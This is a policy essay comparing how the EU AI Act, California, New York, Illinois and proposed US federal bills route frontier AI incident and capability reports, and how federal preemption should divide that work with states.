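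Member states have to tell the Commission more than it has to tell them. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider reports it to the authority in the country where it happened, which must immediately notify the Commission. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. When a model has high-impact capabilities, its provider notifies only the Commission. Member states can then see the model's name on the public list.

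If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without more information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That may be fast enough for investigating a faulty product, but it is too slow for warning hospitals.

Member states have another route through a panel of independent scientists, which can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must set out facts and reasons, but the Act doesn't require a probability. The panel can't send an alert about test results it hasn't been shown. Before the Commission uses its powers in response to an alert, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state has a seat. Member states can also call on the panel's experts for help,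 which matters most to small countries with few specialists.

Each member state has a cyber response team that warns hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The AI Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to tell these teams about a dangerous capability. A hospital in Lyon would hear about a developer's report of the simulated network attack only if officials in Brussels decided to pass it on.

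### What three US states have set up

In California, developers and members of the public can file incident reports through the portal of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal's page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is a good place for a warning to start because it already shares information about cyber threats. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

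Under SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The list does not include counties, cities or hospitals. The law provides a more direct route to local services only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, which can be a police force or a public safety agency.

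New York has put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) doubts that a state financial regulator can oversee Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could. But the department has relevant experience, since it has for years required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. New York's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report.

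Illinois gives the two roles to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Its law also requires outside audits, but Bullock points out that the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors must meet "generally accepted" standards, and the companies they audit pay them. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

An emergency agency knows which hospitals to call and a financial regulator knows how to inspect a reluctant company, but neither is likely to be able to rerun a 32-step network attack test on an unreleased model.

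### California's arrangement with Washington and its own cities

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the federal standard must tell Cal OES. Breaking that standard then also violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding in California on a company that chose it.

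If Cal OES designates a federal standard for incident reporting, developers could avoid filing a second form with the state. But Cal OES could also stop receiving its own copy, because the federal standard doesn't have to require that reports go to California. The designation would cover only incidents, so developers would still have to meet California's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of internal-use assessments.

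California's SB 53 displaces any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies are based, therefore can't require its own capability reports. It can still plan for a hospital losing its network, because such planning doesn't regulate a developer. California has accepted the case for a single set of rules within the state, though many of its politicians resist the same case when Congress makes it for the whole country.

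### Who would receive reports under the federal bills?

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a US House bill, reports would go to the Commerce Department, which could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. The bill defines "agency" as a federal one, so it doesn't provide for sharing reports with California's Office of Emergency Services or a county. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Reports would be exempt from state and local open-records laws.

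No clause in the bill displaces state reporting duties, so a developer might have to file with both Commerce and California unless Cal OES designated the federal standard. The bill's exception for preventing a risk covers only federal agencies. If a state official somehow received a report, she could use it to warn hospitals but not to order the developer to limit access to its model.

Other proposals would displace state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would block some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would move the federal testing body, CAISI, out of the standards institute NIST and make it a regulator with $100 million a year. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026),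 which describes the draft as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft's preemption clause covers state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, and the draft defines development to include safety evaluation before release. The clause would therefore probably preempt a state rule that required notice when an unreleased model passed a listed test, even though the rule would not regulate how the developer builds the model.

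On 23 July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. Its preemption is narrower but has no expiry date. States and their cities could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. "New" could mean obligations that states adopt later, or any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws. That supports the second reading, though a court would start with the text of the bill.

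This clause affects capability notifications because the US House of Representatives' text defines the first area to include telling "any State" a model's capabilities or the results of tests for catastrophic risks. States such as California could therefore not require a developer to report the simulated network attack, even though the bill itself doesn't require the developer to report the test to Commerce when it ends.

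States would still get some information, because a state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and evaluators' reports. Attorneys general could also sue developers, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend theirs, which is a sensible way to avoid punishing a company twice. The weakness is that the bill doesn't give the emergency agencies that would have to warn hospitals a similar right to receive reports. Its 24-hour notice of imminent danger goes to law enforcement, whereas SB 53 also allows notice to a public safety agency.

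The power to stop a model would be mainly federal. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The preemption clause doesn't mention state shutdown orders like those California's agencies have proposed. A developer would surely argue that such an order conflicted with the federal system, and it might win. If it lost, California could be able to shut down a model without being able to demand the reports it would use to decide when to do so.

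Anthropic's draft would also send reports to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws in the same three areas, according to Baker Botts. Sen. Blackburn's office describes a proposal that would instead send reports to the Department of Homeland Security and override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites Reuters in reporting that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely route to action that year, but reported disagreements over how far it should go.

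### The position in December 2026

Congress had not displaced any state's frontier AI law by early December. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to *floor preemption*, under which a state law survives if it protects the public more than the federal one does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

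A federal floor would probably let California add a capability notification, because the federal bill has no equivalent. Incident rules would be harder to compare. For example, a state law might require reports within 48 hours, while a federal law allowed 72 hours but covered more incidents. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties. Comparing individual duties is better for reports, because officials could keep the state's shorter deadline without losing the wider federal scope.

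The White House has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

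EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. EPIC is right that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The president can tell government lawyers to argue that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but a court has to agree.

Pressure can change or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In Utah, a bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House told the Senate majority leader that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the administration helped stop the bill.

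### The case for a central body

The best reason to send reports to a central body is that intelligence on who might want a capability is often classified, and few state officials could see it. Sending a sensitive report to all fifty states would also give foreign spies more places to steal it from.

Expertise is scarce too. Bullock argues that national security could soon require serious AI regulation, that only the federal government has the resources for it, and that an agency can't build the necessary skill in days or months. Bullock therefore concludes that Congress should start early, even if the first rules do little. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely misuse is, but it does assume the agency will use its time well, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

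A central regulator could also demand better reports. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in brief, general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company say more. Under the Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents.

Industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

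Some of this applies to capability reports. If ten developers together filed at most 300 reports a year, sending each one to all fifty states would mean up to 15,000 filings. The extra copies would take little work if the states used identical forms, but if their definitions differed, a company's lawyers might have to decide fifty times whether one test result counted. The point about small businesses is much weaker here, since frontier laws cover only companies that can afford enormous training runs. Different deadlines don't truly conflict either, since a developer that must report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can satisfy both by filing within 72 hours.

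CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, it covers state AI laws in general, so it would be almost no help in estimating the cost of asking a few developers for test results.

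### The case for local bodies

A second recipient is useful if the first one fails. Fire departments, for example, kept receiving chemical inventories after the federal anti-terrorism program lapsed. A federal official might also be busy, doubt the danger or have orders not to embarrass a company. But extra recipients help only if at least one of them has to act, and none had to before the explosion in West, Texas. They also can't help if the developer never files a report, because they all depend on the same company's honesty.

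States have also legislated faster than Congress, which has passed no frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed them, and 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Utah representative Doug Fiefia told the December panel. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years. Growth could slow well before then, but even a much smaller increase could make a list of reportable capabilities written in 2026 obsolete.

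Bullock objects that the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws far beyond frontier safety. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not get around federal slaughterhouse rules by banning the sale of the meat instead. By the same reasoning, a state rule for companies that deploy chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, as well as California's training-data law.

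Bullock is more worried about preempting laws that states have not written yet. Congress rarely passes AI laws, so a federal framework that was good enough in 2026 might stay in place after it became inadequate. He would accept *one-to-one preemption*, in which Congress displaces state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reports only where it creates strong federal ones on the same subjects. He called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written.

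The FRONTIER Act came much closer to this bargain by limiting preemption to three areas. ARI, an advocacy group, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. For capability reports, the bill as introduced also fails Bullock's test, because it would take away states' right to require them without creating an equivalent federal duty.

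Local bodies also have duties that no central recipient can take over. States license hospitals and regulate many utilities, while counties run emergency services and decide where ambulances go when a hospital can't admit patients. These state and county bodies need to know that network attacks may become faster, but they don't need the model's test logs.

The two sides disagree less about catastrophic risk than about AI law in general. Fiefia wants states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and thought courts could then resolve any direct conflicts. Schruers said that a consistent national approach mattered and that preemption was not a goal in itself. A federal duty to report dangerous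 capabilities could satisfy all three if it were as strong as any state's.

### When the developer and the harm are far apart

In August 2026, OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, learned of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported the breach to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

A California notice would have gone to an emergency office about 12,000 kilometres from the people whose insurance scheme was affected. The federal bills would send a notice to Washington, and the AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't list foreign governments among the parties the Commerce Department may share it with. The Great American AI Act would promote alliances with friendly governments on research and technical standards, but this would not set a deadline for warning them. EU law goes a little further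 by allowing the Commission to exchange confidential information it already has with countries that have agreed to protect it.

Australia's states would not have been obvious recipients either, because Medicare is a national scheme. The body closest to the harm from this breach was Australia's central government. The developer was based in another country, so a rule that defined "local" by the developer's address would not have included that government.

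Laws on leaked personal data use a better rule. A company's duty to notify people generally depends on where those people live, not where the company has its offices. Likewise, a developer that learns its model has broken into someone's system should directly tell the owner and the cyber authority in the owner's country at the same time as it tells its own government, so that the warning isn't delayed while one government informs another.

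This rule can't work for a capability notification, because there is no victim yet and the model could threaten hospitals anywhere. A central body therefore has to send the warning by sector, to every hospital or water company it can reach, and ask its foreign counterparts to do the same.

### Dividing the work

A US law could make one civilian federal body responsible for listing the capabilities developers must report, receiving full reports, repeating tests and asking intelligence agencies about threats. These tasks need classified files or rare skills. Within 48 hours of confirming a serious finding, the body would send a short warning to a named emergency office in every state. The warning would cover which kinds of network were exposed, how quickly an attack might unfold and what defenders should do first, without details that could help an attacker.

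States would pass the warning to hospitals and utilities, and counties would revise their emergency plans. State attorneys general could sue a developer for not reporting if the federal government had not acted within a set period, such as 60 days. The federal body would publish how many reports it received each year and how many warnings resulted from them.

Until Congress passes such a law, states could agree on a common form and accept a filing made to any of them, as long as each state received a copy. That would give developers most of the benefit of a single national form. State officials would still lack access to intelligence, so they would need voluntary help from federal agencies.

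The EU needs a smaller change because it already has a central recipient for reports, the AI Office. The office could keep supervising models and be given a fixed deadline for passing short warnings to national cyber response teams. Member states would not need every developer's full report, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

Congress could borrow SB 53's rule for when a federal duty replaces a state one. A state's reporting duty would be suspended only while a federal duty at least as strong covered the same finding, and only if the state received the warnings. If Congress let the federal program expire, as it did with the chemical program, developers would have to resume reporting to the states the next day.
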